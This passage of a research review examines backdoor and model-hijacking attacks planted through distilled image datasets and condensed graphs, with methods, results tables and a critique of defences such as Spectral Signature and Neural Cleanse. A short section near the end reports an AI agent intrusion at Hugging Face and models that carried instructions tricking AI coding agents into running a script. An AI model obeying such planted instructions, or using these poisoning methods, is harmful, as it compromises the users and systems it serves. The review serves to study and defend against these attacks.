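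Neither attack reduced clean accuracy much. An AlexNet reached 64.9% when trained on a CIFAR-10 set distilled without a backdoor, and 63.5% under DOORPING. But some of the models were poor even without a backdoor. With gradient matching, the ConvNet reached only 31% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 44.9% that Zhao and colleagues reported. A model that reads only 20% of house numbers correctly is too inaccurate to deploy. The AlexNet results with the two-level method are more worrying because those models are more accurate. DOORPING also reached over 90% success on CIFAR-100.

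The naive attack seems to fail mainly because of dilution. In one test on STL10, its success rate rose from about 14% to 99% as the share of altered real images grew to half. A larger square also helped. In one setting on FashionMNIST, a square of 16 pixels raised the success rate from 10% to 93%, although clean accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.9%.

DOORPING can also fail when the distilled set is very small. With one image per class, its success rate was 9% to 28% under gradient matching but nearly 100% under the two-level method. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single image made by gradient matching can't represent all the gradients of its class, so the trigger is lost along with much of the other information.

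The backdoor doesn't always carry over to a different kind of network. When sets were made with gradient matching and a ConvNet, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time on both AlexNet and VGG11, for all four datasets. When they were made with AlexNet, it succeeded only 2% to 32% of the time on a ConvNet. Backdoors in sets made with the two-level method usually transferred badly, but the accuracy of other networks trained on those sets was also often close to guessing, so a recipient would have thrown the sets away.

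DOORPING also gives the attacker more than one working trigger. Liu and colleagues saved the triggers from earlier rounds and tried them on a model trained on the final CIFAR-10 set. A trigger from the tenth of 400 rounds still worked every time. The distilled images evidently hold traces of the whole series of triggers, so a recipient who discovers one may not have found them all.

### Which triggers survive?

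Liu and colleagues have no theory of why DOORPING works. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (2023), Chung, Chou and colleagues tried to supply one, and wanted an attack that takes less computing time. They analysed kernel inducing points because that method has an exact formula for the trained model.

Suppose the poisoned real set contains $N_A$ clean records and $N_B$ triggered ones. Chung and colleagues bound the average error of a model trained on the distilled set by

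$$\text{error} \le \text{generalisation gap} + \frac{N_A+N_B}{N}\,\big(\text{conflict loss} + \text{projection loss}\big).$$

$N$ is $N_A$ for clean inputs and $N_B$ for triggered ones. A backdoor succeeds when both errors are small. With 50,000 clean records and 500 triggered ones, the fraction is about 1 for clean inputs and 101 for triggered inputs. A small loss could therefore ruin the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy, which is consistent with the failures of the naive attack.

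The conflict loss measures how badly a model fits the poisoned set before any compression. If the clean records call a picture a dog and the triggered records call a nearly identical picture a cat, no model can get both right. With $n = N_A + N_B$, all the labels in a matrix $Y$ and all the similarities between records in $K$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\|Y - K(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}Y\right\|^2.$$

The projection loss measures how much information is lost in compression by comparing the outputs of a model trained on the whole poisoned set with those of the closest model that a distilled set of the chosen size can produce. Chung and colleagues compare this compression to summarising a 10,000-word article in 100 words, where a simple article loses less than a complicated one.

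The generalisation gap is the difbetween the error on records in the real set and the error on new records. Their bound on this gap grows with $\Gamma$, the largest distance between any two inputs of the same kind. A bigger trigger covers more of each picture, so triggered pictures look more alike and $\Gamma$ shrinks. This makes new triggered pictures easier for the model to recognise.

The proof needs two repairs. With squared errors, the sum of the conflict and projection losses needs an extra factor of 2. The more serious problem is that the bound on the projection loss allows a different ideal distilled set for each real record. A set that contains the record reproduces it perfectly, so the bound as printed is always zero, even though distillation loses information. Using one distilled set for all records, with a larger constant, would fix this.

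Chung and colleagues derived two trigger designs from the theory. Simple-trigger only reduces the generalisation gap, by enlarging the white square. They tested it with 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, first with the kernel model that the images were made for and then with a ResNet:

| Side of the square (pixels) | Share of the picture covered | Success, kernel model (%) | Success, ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
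| 2 | 0.4% | 65.7 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 90.6 | 25.3 |
| 8 | 6.3% | 98.3 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 25% | 99.9 | 81.3 |
| 32 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

The kernel results follow the theory closely, and clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the 42.6% reached without an attack. At full size, however, the trigger replaces the whole picture with a blank white image, which anyone would notice, and the model only has to learn that this image belongs to the attacker's class. The smallest square worked much better here than in most of Liu and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Chung and colleagues made a triggered copy of every real image instead of altering 1% of them.

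Their second design, relax-trigger, blends a pattern into the whole picture at 30% strength. Triggered pictures still differ from one another by 70% as much as the originals did (the paper says 30%, which doesn't follow from its own formula). The generalisation gap therefore stays fairly large, and the attacker tunes the pattern to reduce the other two losses. Relax-trigger replaces the projection loss with a simpler measure based on a fixed set distilled from clean data. A good pattern lets the poisoned data compress into something close to that clean set, which also protects clean accuracy.

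On CIFAR-10, a plain white pattern at 30% strength succeeded 75.9% of the time and the tuned pattern succeeded 100% of the time. Clean accuracy was between 41% and 42% for both. On GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, tuning raised the success rate from 62.7% to 95.3%. DOORPING averaged 80% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and 90% on GTSRB, with a standard deviation of 30 points. These standard deviations would result if DOORPING succeeded completely in most runs and failed completely in the rest.

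Relax-trigger fixes the trigger pattern before the final distillation starts, so in principle someone who controls only the real data could use it. An honest distiller would then pass the backdoor on without knowing.

The theory applies to kernel models with squared error, smooth functions and bounded inputs. Ordinary networks follow it only loosely. On the ResNet, trigger squares covering up to 6% of the image had little effect, although they had worked 66% to 98% of the time on the kernel model. Clean accuracy also fell, to between 23% and 29%, so the ResNet had learned both the normal task and the backdoor less well. The analysis doesn't cover gradient or distribution matching either, but later tests found that relax-trigger often works with those methods.

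### Hiding the trigger

A pattern spread across the whole picture may survive distillation, but people can see it. Two 2026 attacks, by largely the same group, try to avoid this. In their paper on SNEAKDOOR, Yang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the poisoned distilled set is hard to tell from a clean one, by eye or by statistical test, and a test image with the trigger looks like the same image without it.

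They mainly score the second part. Their three measures are structural similarity, the signal-to-noise ratio (which compares pixels) and a score for how recognisable the image is to a standard network. All three are applied to triggered test images, so they don't show how suspicious the distilled set looks.

SNEAKDOOR alters each picture differently instead of adding a fixed trigger. The attacker first trains a network on a clean distilled set and finds the two classes it confuses most, for example cats that it mistakes for dogs. The attacker then trains a second network, the generator, to make small changes to each cat picture so that the first network classifies it as a dog. The attacker adds these altered cats to the real dogs, labels them "dog" and distils the dog class again. Because the altered pictures already resemble dogs to the network, they disturb the class relatively little.

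The choice of classes matters. When Yang and colleagues picked an arbitrary pair of classes on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time, but structural similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.13 and clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 59.1%.

They also prove a bound on how far the poisoned distilled set can be from a clean one. It depends on

$$\frac{L^2\,\rho\,(L\alpha\varepsilon + \delta)}{\lambda\mu}.$$

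Here $\rho$ is the share of triggered images, $\alpha\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel, $L$ limits how fast the features can change, and $\delta$ is the distance between the two classes. In the denominator, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ describe an extra penalty on the synthetic images that makes the optimisation well behaved. Standard distribution matching has no such penalty, so $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Yang and colleagues don't estimate the bound for any real dataset, so the evidence for stealth has to come from the experiments.

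Those experiments show that less noticeable changes succeed less often. On STL10 with distribution matching, the smallest changes tested gave a structural similarity of 0.95 and a success rate of 77.6%. Changes three times as large lowered the similarity to 0.80 and raised the success rate to 97.3%. With three other distillation methods, the smallest changes succeeded only 54% to 68% of the time. Clean accuracy hardly depended on the size of the change.

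SNEAKDOOR also needs many altered images. It worked best when the number of triggered images added was half the number of clean images in the target class. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2,500 images, five times as many as DOORPING alters. When the proportion was a tenth instead of half, the success rate on STL10 fell from 97–100% to 51–88%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The most serious restriction is that the attacker can't freely choose which mistake the model makes. SNEAKDOOR makes the model misclassify one class as one other class, and the easiest pair depends on the data. Yang and colleagues concede that the attack may work less well when the attacker wants a specific mistake, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

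*InkDrop* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) defines stealth in the same two parts and uses the same scores. The attacker picks a target class, and the method finds the class that a network most easily mistakes for it. From that class, it selects the pictures that already look most like the target. A generator learns to alter these pictures so that their features and the network's outputs for them resemble the target's. The changes should also be as small as possible and imperceptible according to a model of human perception. Across the target classes tested, the attack's success rate was between 91% and 100%.

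In the paper's tests on STL10, matching the features alone gave 86.7% success and a structural similarity of 0.16. Matching the outputs as well raised success to 100% but lowered the similarity to −0.03. Adding the two aims that restrain the changes raised the similarity to 0.13 without reducing success. That is still very low for a trigger the paper describes as imperceptible, and SNEAKDOOR reached about 0.80 on the same dataset. The sample pictures in the paper look better than this score suggests, so either the score or the samples may be unrepresentative.

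### The attacks side by side

Both papers compare their attack with the four older ones, using 50 images per class. The table shows the success rate followed by the clean accuracy, both in per cent, for sets distilled with a ConvNet. DM is ordinary distribution matching, IDM is the improved version by Zhao, Li and colleagues, and DAM is a variant that also matches which parts of a picture the network responds to.

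| Attack | CIFAR-10, DM | CIFAR-10, IDM | CIFAR-10, DAM | STL10, DM | STL10, IDM | STL10, DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.3 / 63.2 | 10.3 / 65.2 | 8.6 / 58.2 | 10.3 / 62.1 | 10.2 / 66.7 | 8.8 / 54.9 |
| DOORPING | 98.8 / 62.1 | 16.5 / 65.4 | 100 / 53.1 | 14.9 / 57.7 | 31.4 / 66.1 | 100 / 53.3 |
| Simple-trigger | 59.0 / 58.4 | 14.2 / 65.2 | 67.4 / 53.7 | 9.6 / 59.7 | 10.0 / 65.8 | 10.3 / 53.5 |
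| Relax-trigger | 100 / 57.4 | 52.2 / 65.3 | 100 / 55.9 | 100 / 59.6 | 95.4 / 65.8 | 100 / 53.5 |
| SNEAKDOOR | 98.9 / 62.6 | 97.5 / 64.3 | 97.9 / 59.1 | 97.3 / 59.8 | 97.9 / 65.8 | 99.2 / 53.2 |
| InkDrop | 99.7 / 62.2 | 100 / 64.7 | 99.3 / 58.7 | 100 / 58.1 | 93.3 / 64.8 | 100 / 53.5 |

The two new attacks are the only ones that succeed in every column. The naive attack has almost no effect here, so its clean accuracy roughly approximates that of an unpoisoned set. Against that baseline, SNEAKDOOR loses at most 2.3 points and InkDrop at most 4.0, while relax-trigger loses nearly six in the first column. Relax-trigger is still competitive on STL10. The InkDrop paper lists its success rate there with distribution matching as only 9.6% in the text, but as 99.96% in the table.

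DOORPING did poorly on STL10 in the SNEAKDOOR experiments, but Liu and colleagues reported 98% to 100% success with their ConvNet and ten images per class. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the SNEAKDOOR experiments used 96 by 96, so a four-pixel trigger covered a ninth as much of the picture. The choice of network also matters. With a version of AlexNet in place of the ConvNet, DOORPING reached 100% in all six columns, though its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary distribution matching was about nine points below SNEAKDOOR's. The two papers also report different success rates for DOORPING on Tiny-ImageNet with IDM, 8.9% in one and 100% in the other.

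The success rates don't all measure the same thing, because DOORPING's trigger is meant to work on a picture of any class, while SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop each alter pictures from one class that the network already tends to confuse with the target class. SNEAKDOOR's published rates on STL10 are consistent with testing on 800 images, the number of test images in one class.

InkDrop's rates seem to come from an even narrower test. They match whole-number counts out of 30 images on STL10, 300 on CIFAR-10 and 360 on FashionMNIST, each equal to 6% of the training images in one class. These appear to be the easily confused images that the method selects for the attack. If so, the rates show how well InkDrop works on its chosen training images, and it might do worse on new images of the same class.

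The stealth scores also have problems. On CIFAR-10 with distribution matching, SNEAKDOOR had a structural similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.15 for the naive attack and 0.08 for DOORPING. A four-pixel square leaves more than 99% of a CIFAR-10 picture unchanged and should score close to 1, so either the older attacks used larger triggers in this comparison or Yang and colleagues calculated the score in an unusual way. Simple-trigger scored 0.69, higher than SNEAKDOOR, though it succeeded much less often. SNEAKDOOR's triggers are probably harder to see than relax-trigger's pattern, which scored −0.01, but the size of their advantage over a small square is uncertain.

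### What the attacks assume about the recipient

All four papers assume that the recipient trusts the distilled set and trains a model on it as usual. In the main tests, the recipient trains only on the distilled images and the labels supplied with them, so the results don't show what would happen if a recipient such as a hospital added a few hundred of its own records.

Liu and colleagues mostly assume that the recipient trains the same kind of network as the distiller. They regard this as a limitation of distillation itself, a view that was more reasonable for the methods they studied than for later ones. Chung and colleagues design their triggers for one kernel.

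With SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop, the attacker doesn't need to know which network the recipient will train. Excluding tests with gradient matching, SNEAKDOOR succeeded at least 90% of the time in 21 of 27 tests on a different network, and its lowest success rate was 54%. With gradient matching it sometimes failed completely, but networks trained on those distilled sets were also less accurate. InkDrop succeeded at least 96.7% of the time in every test on a different network, though the same doubt applies about which pictures it was tested on. Both papers use ordinary networks such as VGG11 and ResNet-18, trained only on the distilled images. Neither paper tests a recipient who starts from a large pretrained model, which may depend less on the distilled images and so learn less from them.

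The attacker also needs access to the model's inputs once the recipient is using it. A fixed square is easy to add to a picture, but SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop require the attacker to run a generator on each picture and change its pixels before the model receives it. An attacker could do that when uploading files to an online service, but not when standing in front of a camera.

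## What other attacks work through distilled data?

In the attacks described so far, a dishonest distiller plants a backdoor in an image classifier. Other researchers have studied different attackers, different goals and recipients who use other kinds of data.

### Tampering with a finished set

*Poisoned Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an intermediary, who intercepts a distilled set, alters its images and passes them on. It works much better than stamping a trigger onto finished distilled images, which Liu and colleagues had tried with little success. Their result had made an intermediary look like the least dangerous attacker. In the new attack, the intermediary has no real data and doesn't know which distillation method the distiller used or which network the recipient will train.

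The lack of real images is the main difficulty. The backdoor has to work when someone puts the trigger on a real photograph, and distilled images often look nothing like photographs. The attacker therefore makes substitutes, which Yang, Yan and colleagues call conceptual archetypes:

1. The attacker trains a network on the intercepted set.
2. For each class, the attacker starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the trained network assigns the image to that class. Five such images per class serve as archetypes.
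3. The attacker stamps a square trigger in the bottom right corner of each archetype.
4. The attacker adjusts the distilled images so that a network trained on them gives the stamped archetypes the attacker's label, but otherwise learns much as it would have from the original set.

An archetype for "cat" only has to produce features in the network similar to those of real cats, so it doesn't have to look like a cat to a person. Yang, Yan and colleagues plotted the features of archetypes and real images for MNIST, and the two overlapped closely. They show no such plot for photographs, which are harder.

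The last step minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha\,\big[-\log p(\hat{x}')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\big\|\nabla_\theta L_S - \nabla_\theta L_{\hat S}\big\|^2.$$

Here $p(\hat{x}')$ is the probability that the attacker's network gives the target label to a stamped archetype, $S$ is the intercepted set, $\hat S$ is the altered copy and $\Theta$ is the set of network weights. The second part is gradient matching against the intercepted set instead of the real one, so that training follows nearly the same path. After each round, the attacker trains the network further on the original set so that the match also covers later stages of training.

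As printed, the first part depends only on the network and the archetypes, so changing a distilled image wouldn't affect it. The network presumably takes a training step on the altered images first, as in the original two-level method.

In the table, the recipient trains the same small convolutional network as the attacker for 100 epochs. All figures except IPC are percentages.

| Distillation method | Dataset | IPC | Accuracy, original set | Accuracy, altered set | Attack success rate |
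|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | MNIST | 10 | 95.7 | 90.4 | 100 |
| Gradient matching | FashionMNIST | 10 | 78.8 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Gradient matching | SVHN | 1 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 100 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 100 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 42.6 | 35.9 | 100 |
| Improved gradient matching (DSA) | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 44.2 | 34.8 | 100 |
| Trajectory matching | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 51.7 | 37.8 | 100 |
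| Distribution matching | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-100 | 1 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 99.8 |
| Improved gradient matching (DSA) | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 41.9 |

The backdoor almost always works, but it reduces accuracy more than Yang, Yan and colleagues suggest when they call the loss acceptable. On CIFAR-10, every altered set with 10 or 50 images per class gives 35% to 38% accuracy, regardless of how accurate the original set was. The set made by distribution matching loses 19 points and becomes less useful than 500 random real photographs, which gave 43% in Zhao and Bilen's tests. A recipient with some test data would notice a drop that large if the distiller had published the expected accuracy.

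Yang, Yan and colleagues also varied how long the recipient trains on sets made by gradient matching, from 10 to 100 epochs. The attack's success rate was at least 99.5% throughout, except on CIFAR-100, where it was 23% after 10 epochs and 97% after 30.

The attack is less reliable when the recipient trains a different network. With 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, it succeeded at least 90% of the time on VGG11, VGG16 and ResNet-34, but its success rate ranged from 51% to 100% on ResNet-18 and from 41% to 98% on AlexNet. *Dark Distillation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports a standard deviation of 41 points for the 41% AlexNet result, so the attack probably worked in some runs and failed in others. On CIFAR-100 with one image per class made by gradient matching, it failed completely on AlexNet and ResNet-18, but those networks also learned almost nothing from the unaltered set. With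 DSA images instead, it succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18 but only 1% on AlexNet.

Some of the high success rates also come from very poor models. A VGG16 trained on one altered trajectory-matched set had a success rate of 99% but an accuracy of 11.5%. A network that gave every CIFAR-10 picture the attacker's label would have a success rate of 100% and an accuracy of 10%. Yang, Yan and colleagues don't report how often these networks choose that label without a trigger, so it is hard to tell whether they learned a backdoor or a strong bias toward the label. The success rate fell to about 20% when the attacker used AlexNet instead of the small convolutional network.

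The attack took only about 42 seconds on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 with one image per class. The changes to the images are also slight, and a recipient who has never seen the original set has nothing to compare them with.

The recipient therefore has to trust the distiller, the website that hosts the file, and anyone who passed on a copy, including earlier recipients. A distiller who does everything correctly can still get the blame for a backdoor that someone else added.

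Yang, Yan and colleagues consider this attacker more realistic than a distiller who poisons the data, because owners have little reason to sabotage their own datasets. Their argument makes sense for a hospital that distils its own records, but not for a hired distillation service or an anonymous seller.

### A hidden second task

In model hijacking, the attacker tries to make the recipient's model learn an extra task. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a recipient who fine-tunes a pretrained network on a distilled set from an outside provider. The network learns the task the recipient wanted, such as recognising animals and vehicles, but also one the provider chose, such as reading handwritten digits.

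In a hijacking attack, the attacker submits a picture of a digit, gets back an ordinary label such as "cat", and uses a private list to translate "cat" to 3. Unlike a backdoor, hijacking needs no trigger, and the model doesn't have to make mistakes on the recipient's inputs.

To make such a set, the provider first pairs each class of the open task with a class of the hidden one. An image network called the Transporter then combines a picture $x_o$ from the open task with a picture $x_h$ from the paired hidden class. The result, $x_c$, should look like the first picture but have the features of the second:

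$$\lambda_v\|x_c - x_o\| + \lambda_s\|F(x_c) - F(x_h)\|.$$

$F$ is the features that a pretrained network computes, and the two $\lambda$ values balance the aims. In the example, the provider would mix every cat with a 3. The label "cat" is then right for both tasks, and a network trained on these pictures learns to label both cats and 3s as "cat".

The provider then distils the mixed pictures. It cuts each one into patches, keeps those that a trained network classifies most confidently and joins four of them into each synthetic image. Finally, it adds soft labels and uses trajectory matching to preserve the hidden task. Accuracy on the hidden task was much lower without trajectory matching.

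Shi, Chen and colleagues mostly used 50 images per class, which is 500 images for a ten-class task and 5,000 for a hundred classes. Accuracy on the open task stayed within 1.52 points of that from a clean distilled set of the same size. These are some of their results in per cent:

| Open task | Hidden task | Recipient's network | Accuracy, open task | Accuracy, hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
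| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | ResNet-18 | 67.8 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | DenseNet-121 | 65.7 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | MobileNetV3 | 63.9 | 95.5 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 100 other ImageNet classes | ResNet-18 | 56.7 | 69.6 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 100 other ImageNet classes | VGG16 | 50.2 | 60.2 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on MNIST and 1% on the hidden ImageNet classes. With 25 images per class, accuracy on the hidden task was still above 84% in the ten-class tests, but accuracy on the open task fell. The attack also worked when the recipient mixed in some real images, and weakened sharply only when more than 70% of the data was real.

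In the paper's title, "the fewest samples" refers to the size of the distilled set used for hijacking. Every image in that set carries the hidden task, so the provider isn't hiding a few bad images among many good ones. Shi, Chen and colleagues gave two older hijacking attacks half of the training data, but these still did worse than the new attack on both tasks.

The ImageNet results probably depend heavily on pretraining. The recipient's networks had already trained on ImageNet, including the hidden classes, so the distilled set only had to link features they had already learned to the right labels. MNIST is an easy task for almost any network.

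The motive for this attack is less clear. A provider who has the data for the hidden task could train their own model for it, and a digit reader takes little computing power to run. Shi, Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker might want to use someone else's computers or make the model's owner legally responsible for an illegal service. In either case, the attacker must be able to send inputs to the finished model and see its answers.

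### Backdoors in condensed graphs

The same weakness exists outside images. In *Backdoor Graph Condensation*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) attack networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. In one case, condensation replaces the 153,932 training nodes of a graph from Reddit with 154 synthetic ones.

In BGC, the attacker is the company that condenses the graph. It has the whole graph and controls the condensation, but doesn't know which network the customer will train. BGC poisons the original graph because adding triggers to the condensed graph damaged accuracy, and strange connections are easy to notice among its 154 nodes.

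A trigger here is a group of four extra nodes attached to an existing one. A small network, the generator, generates a different group for each node. In every round of condensation, the attacker trains a stand-in for the customer's network on the current synthetic graph, then updates the generator so that the stand-in assigns the attacker's label to triggered nodes. The attacker then attaches the new triggers to the chosen nodes of the real graph, gives those nodes the attacker's label and updates the synthetic graph. DOORPING also updates its trigger throughout distillation, but uses the same trigger for every image.

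To choose which nodes to poison, BGC groups the nodes of each class into clusters with similar features. Nodes near the centre of a cluster are typical of it and have a strong influence on the condensed graph. But some of them have many connections, and mislabelling those would confuse the network about all their neighbours. BGC therefore scores each node $v$ by

$$m(v) = \|h_v - h_c\| + \lambda\deg(v),$$

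where $h_v$ is the node's feature list, $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster and $\deg(v)$ is its number of connections. A typical node with few connections has a low score, yet the paper says BGC selects the highest scores. This is probably a slip, since the highest scores would belong to unusual or well-connected nodes. Choosing nodes by score worked better than choosing them at random.

The number of poisoned nodes can be tiny. Wu and colleagues used 180 on Reddit, about 0.1% of the training nodes, and 80 on Flickr, about 0.2%. On the two small citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer, they used a poisoning ratio of 10%. The table gives results in per cent for GCond, a standard condensation method based on gradient matching:

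| Graph | Training nodes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 100 |
| Citeseer | 120 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 100 |
| Flickr | 44,625 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 99.8 |
| Reddit | 153,932 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 100 |

Across four condensation methods, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 1.5 points. Without the attack, networks gave the attacker's label less than 18% of the time.

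The backdoor also worked on six kinds of network, with success rates between 89% and 100%. Clean accuracy sometimes dropped more in these tests. One kind of network's accuracy on Citeseer fell from 71.3% to 47.7%, which a customer with test data would probably notice.

Wu and colleagues mention fraud detection as a use of graph networks. A fraudster who knew about the backdoor could open four fake accounts and link them to a real one in the pattern the generator produces to get the real account classified as honest. The fraudster would need access to the generator and the ability to add nodes to the graph while the model is in use. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who sees only part of the graph might produce weaker triggers, and that one who can't observe the condensation can't keep updating the triggers.

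Distilled data for text classifiers can also carry backdoors. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes one that exploits the data's "distilled attention labels", which influence how much weight the network gives each part of a text.

### Access, harm and realism

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the model does | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Distillation | A finished distilled set and a way to replace it | Gives the attacker's label when it sees a trigger | Better sets lose a lot of accuracy |
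| Osmosis Distillation | Control of the distillation, and access to the finished model | Performs a second task | The recipient must fine-tune on an outsider's distilled set |
| BGC | The whole graph, control of the condensation, and a way to add nodes later | Gives the attacker's label to nodes with a trigger | The customer must hand its graph to a dishonest company |

Poisoned Distillation needs the least access of the three attacks, so it would be the most worrying if organisations began to share distilled sets publicly. For now, it is easier to notice than BGC because it lowers the model's accuracy. BGC hardly affects the standard results but requires full control of the condensation. Both could directly harm people who rely on the model's answers, while hijacking mainly harms the model's owner through wasted computing and legal risk.

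All three depend on people sharing distilled datasets, which few seem to do. Shi, Chen and colleagues write that recipients could get distilled sets from Hugging Face or Kaggle, two websites where people share data, and link to one example on each. Judging by their names, the first is data for distilling an image generator, which is model distillation rather than dataset distillation, and the second is a table of ice hockey scores.

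### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

There is no publicly known case of anyone attacking a model through a distilled dataset. This is only mildly reassuring, because few organisations seem to use distilled data, and a victim might never discover a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact.

Attackers target the places where people share models and data. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing pipeline. The intruder used the dataset to break into the company's systems, not to corrupt a model through training. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public datasets, but anyone who could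 alter them would have the access that Poisoned Distillation needs.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, and none of the attacks involved poisoned training data. Two models had malware attached to the model file, and three contained instructions that trick AI coding agents into downloading and running a script.

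*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft paper by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. It describes what such an attack could do, but concerns ordinary training data, not distilled sets.

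## Can the recipient detect or prevent a corrupted distilled set?

A recipient can look for a backdoor in the distilled images, in the model it trains on them, or in the images the model later receives. Existing defences often fail at all three points, though some do better than the attack papers suggest. Each research group tested defences against its own attacks, so it had little reason to tune the defences. The defences were also developed on ordinary training sets with thousands of images per class.

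### Screening the images

Spectral Signature is a typical screening method. The defender trains a network on the suspicious set, collects the features $h_i$ of each image in a class and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image then gets the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the class average. The defender discards the images with the highest scores and trains again.

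This only works if most of the class is clean. Suppose a trigger raises some feature by 1. If one image in ten contains the trigger, that image lies 0.9 above the class average and the others lie 0.1 below it. If all ten contain it, the average rises by 1 and no image stands out. Distillation can easily produce the second case, because every synthetic image in the attacker's class is made from the same mixture of clean and triggered records.

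Liu and colleagues tried three screening methods on sets poisoned by DOORPING. Spectral Signature gave the backdoored images a lower average score than the clean ones in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset, network and distillation method. SCAn, which tests whether a class looks like a mixture of two groups, flagged none of the attacker's classes. SPECTRE, a refinement of Spectral Signature, sorted the images perfectly for SVHN sets made with the two-level method, but averaged 61% over all 16 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. For the SPECTRE test, Liu and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and backdoored distilled images in the attacker's class, whereas a real recipient might have only the backdoored ones.

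Chung and colleagues tested screening against relax-trigger, the pattern blended into the whole picture. They then trained a ResNet on the images left after screening. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Screening method | CIFAR-10, 100 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images | GTSRB, 430 images | GTSRB, 2,150 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 / 26.3 | 90.9 / 34.0 | 69.1 / 37.5 | 65.3 / 75.4 |
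| SCAn | 55.6 / 27.2 | 82.6 / 35.4 | 53.7 / 36.9 | 70.5 / 82.5 |
| Activation clustering | 44.6 / 26.2 | 58.2 / 33.2 | 28.3 / 23.9 | 61.8 / 65.8 |
| Spectral Signature | 6.0 / 21.1 | 29.0 / 32.5 | 25.1 / 13.4 | 26.0 / 40.0 |
| STRIP, adapted for screening | 50.3 / 25.1 | 83.4 / 34.3 | 50.5 / 30.9 | 63.8 / 72.4 |

Spectral Signature cut the success of the relax-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 with 500 images from 91% to 29%, and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Chung and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that relax-trigger evades every defence they tried. On the traffic signs, however, Spectral Signature lowered accuracy by 24 to 35 points, which few recipients would accept.

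Their conclusion about simple-trigger fits their own figures less well. They write that when the trigger is full size, replacing the picture with a white image, most of the defences lower accuracy by over 7% and are therefore ineffective. Yet the adapted version of STRIP reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to zero, while accuracy fell from 29.0% to 25.7%. On the larger GTSRB set, it also removed the backdoor completely, and accuracy rose from 74.1% to 83.4%.

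### What makes a distilled set hard to screen?

The attack papers disagree about whether a person could spot a poisoned distilled set by looking at it. Liu and colleagues call it trivial to inspect 100 images, and Yang and colleagues, in their InkDrop paper, also say that a small set is easier to inspect. Chung and colleagues expect a trigger to be almost invisible after distillation. The papers even disagree about the same attack. Liu and colleagues say that nobody can make out the naive trigger in their distilled images, while the InkDrop paper shows older attacks leaving unnatural patterns that reveal the poisoning. None of these papers reports a test in which people tried to sort clean distilled images from poisoned ones. Clean distilled images often look like noise too, so people might well struggle to tell them apart.

 

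With only ten images per class, outlier statistics are unreliable, and discarding even one suspicious image can hurt accuracy. A defender who drops 5% of 5,000 photographs loses almost nothing, but each of ten distilled images may hold a tenth of what the model learns about its class. Chung and colleagues suggest that defences may work better on larger distilled sets. Their tests at two sizes come closest to checking this directly, and the results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signature reduced accuracy less with 500 images than with 100, but it also left more of the backdoor in place.

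A recipient may also have no clean data for comparison. The tests don't measure how much this would weaken the defences, because several of them had plenty of clean data. Liu and colleagues gave one defence the whole original test set and gave a second defence 5% of the clean dataset, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 photographs. A hospital that receives a distilled set because it has few records of its own would have less to compare it against.

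### Scanning and repairing the model

Neural Cleanse searches a trained model for signs of a trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. A backdoored class should need an unusually small patch. If $s_c$ is the patch size for class $c$, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_c - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{MAD}(s)},$$

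where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 counts as a warning.

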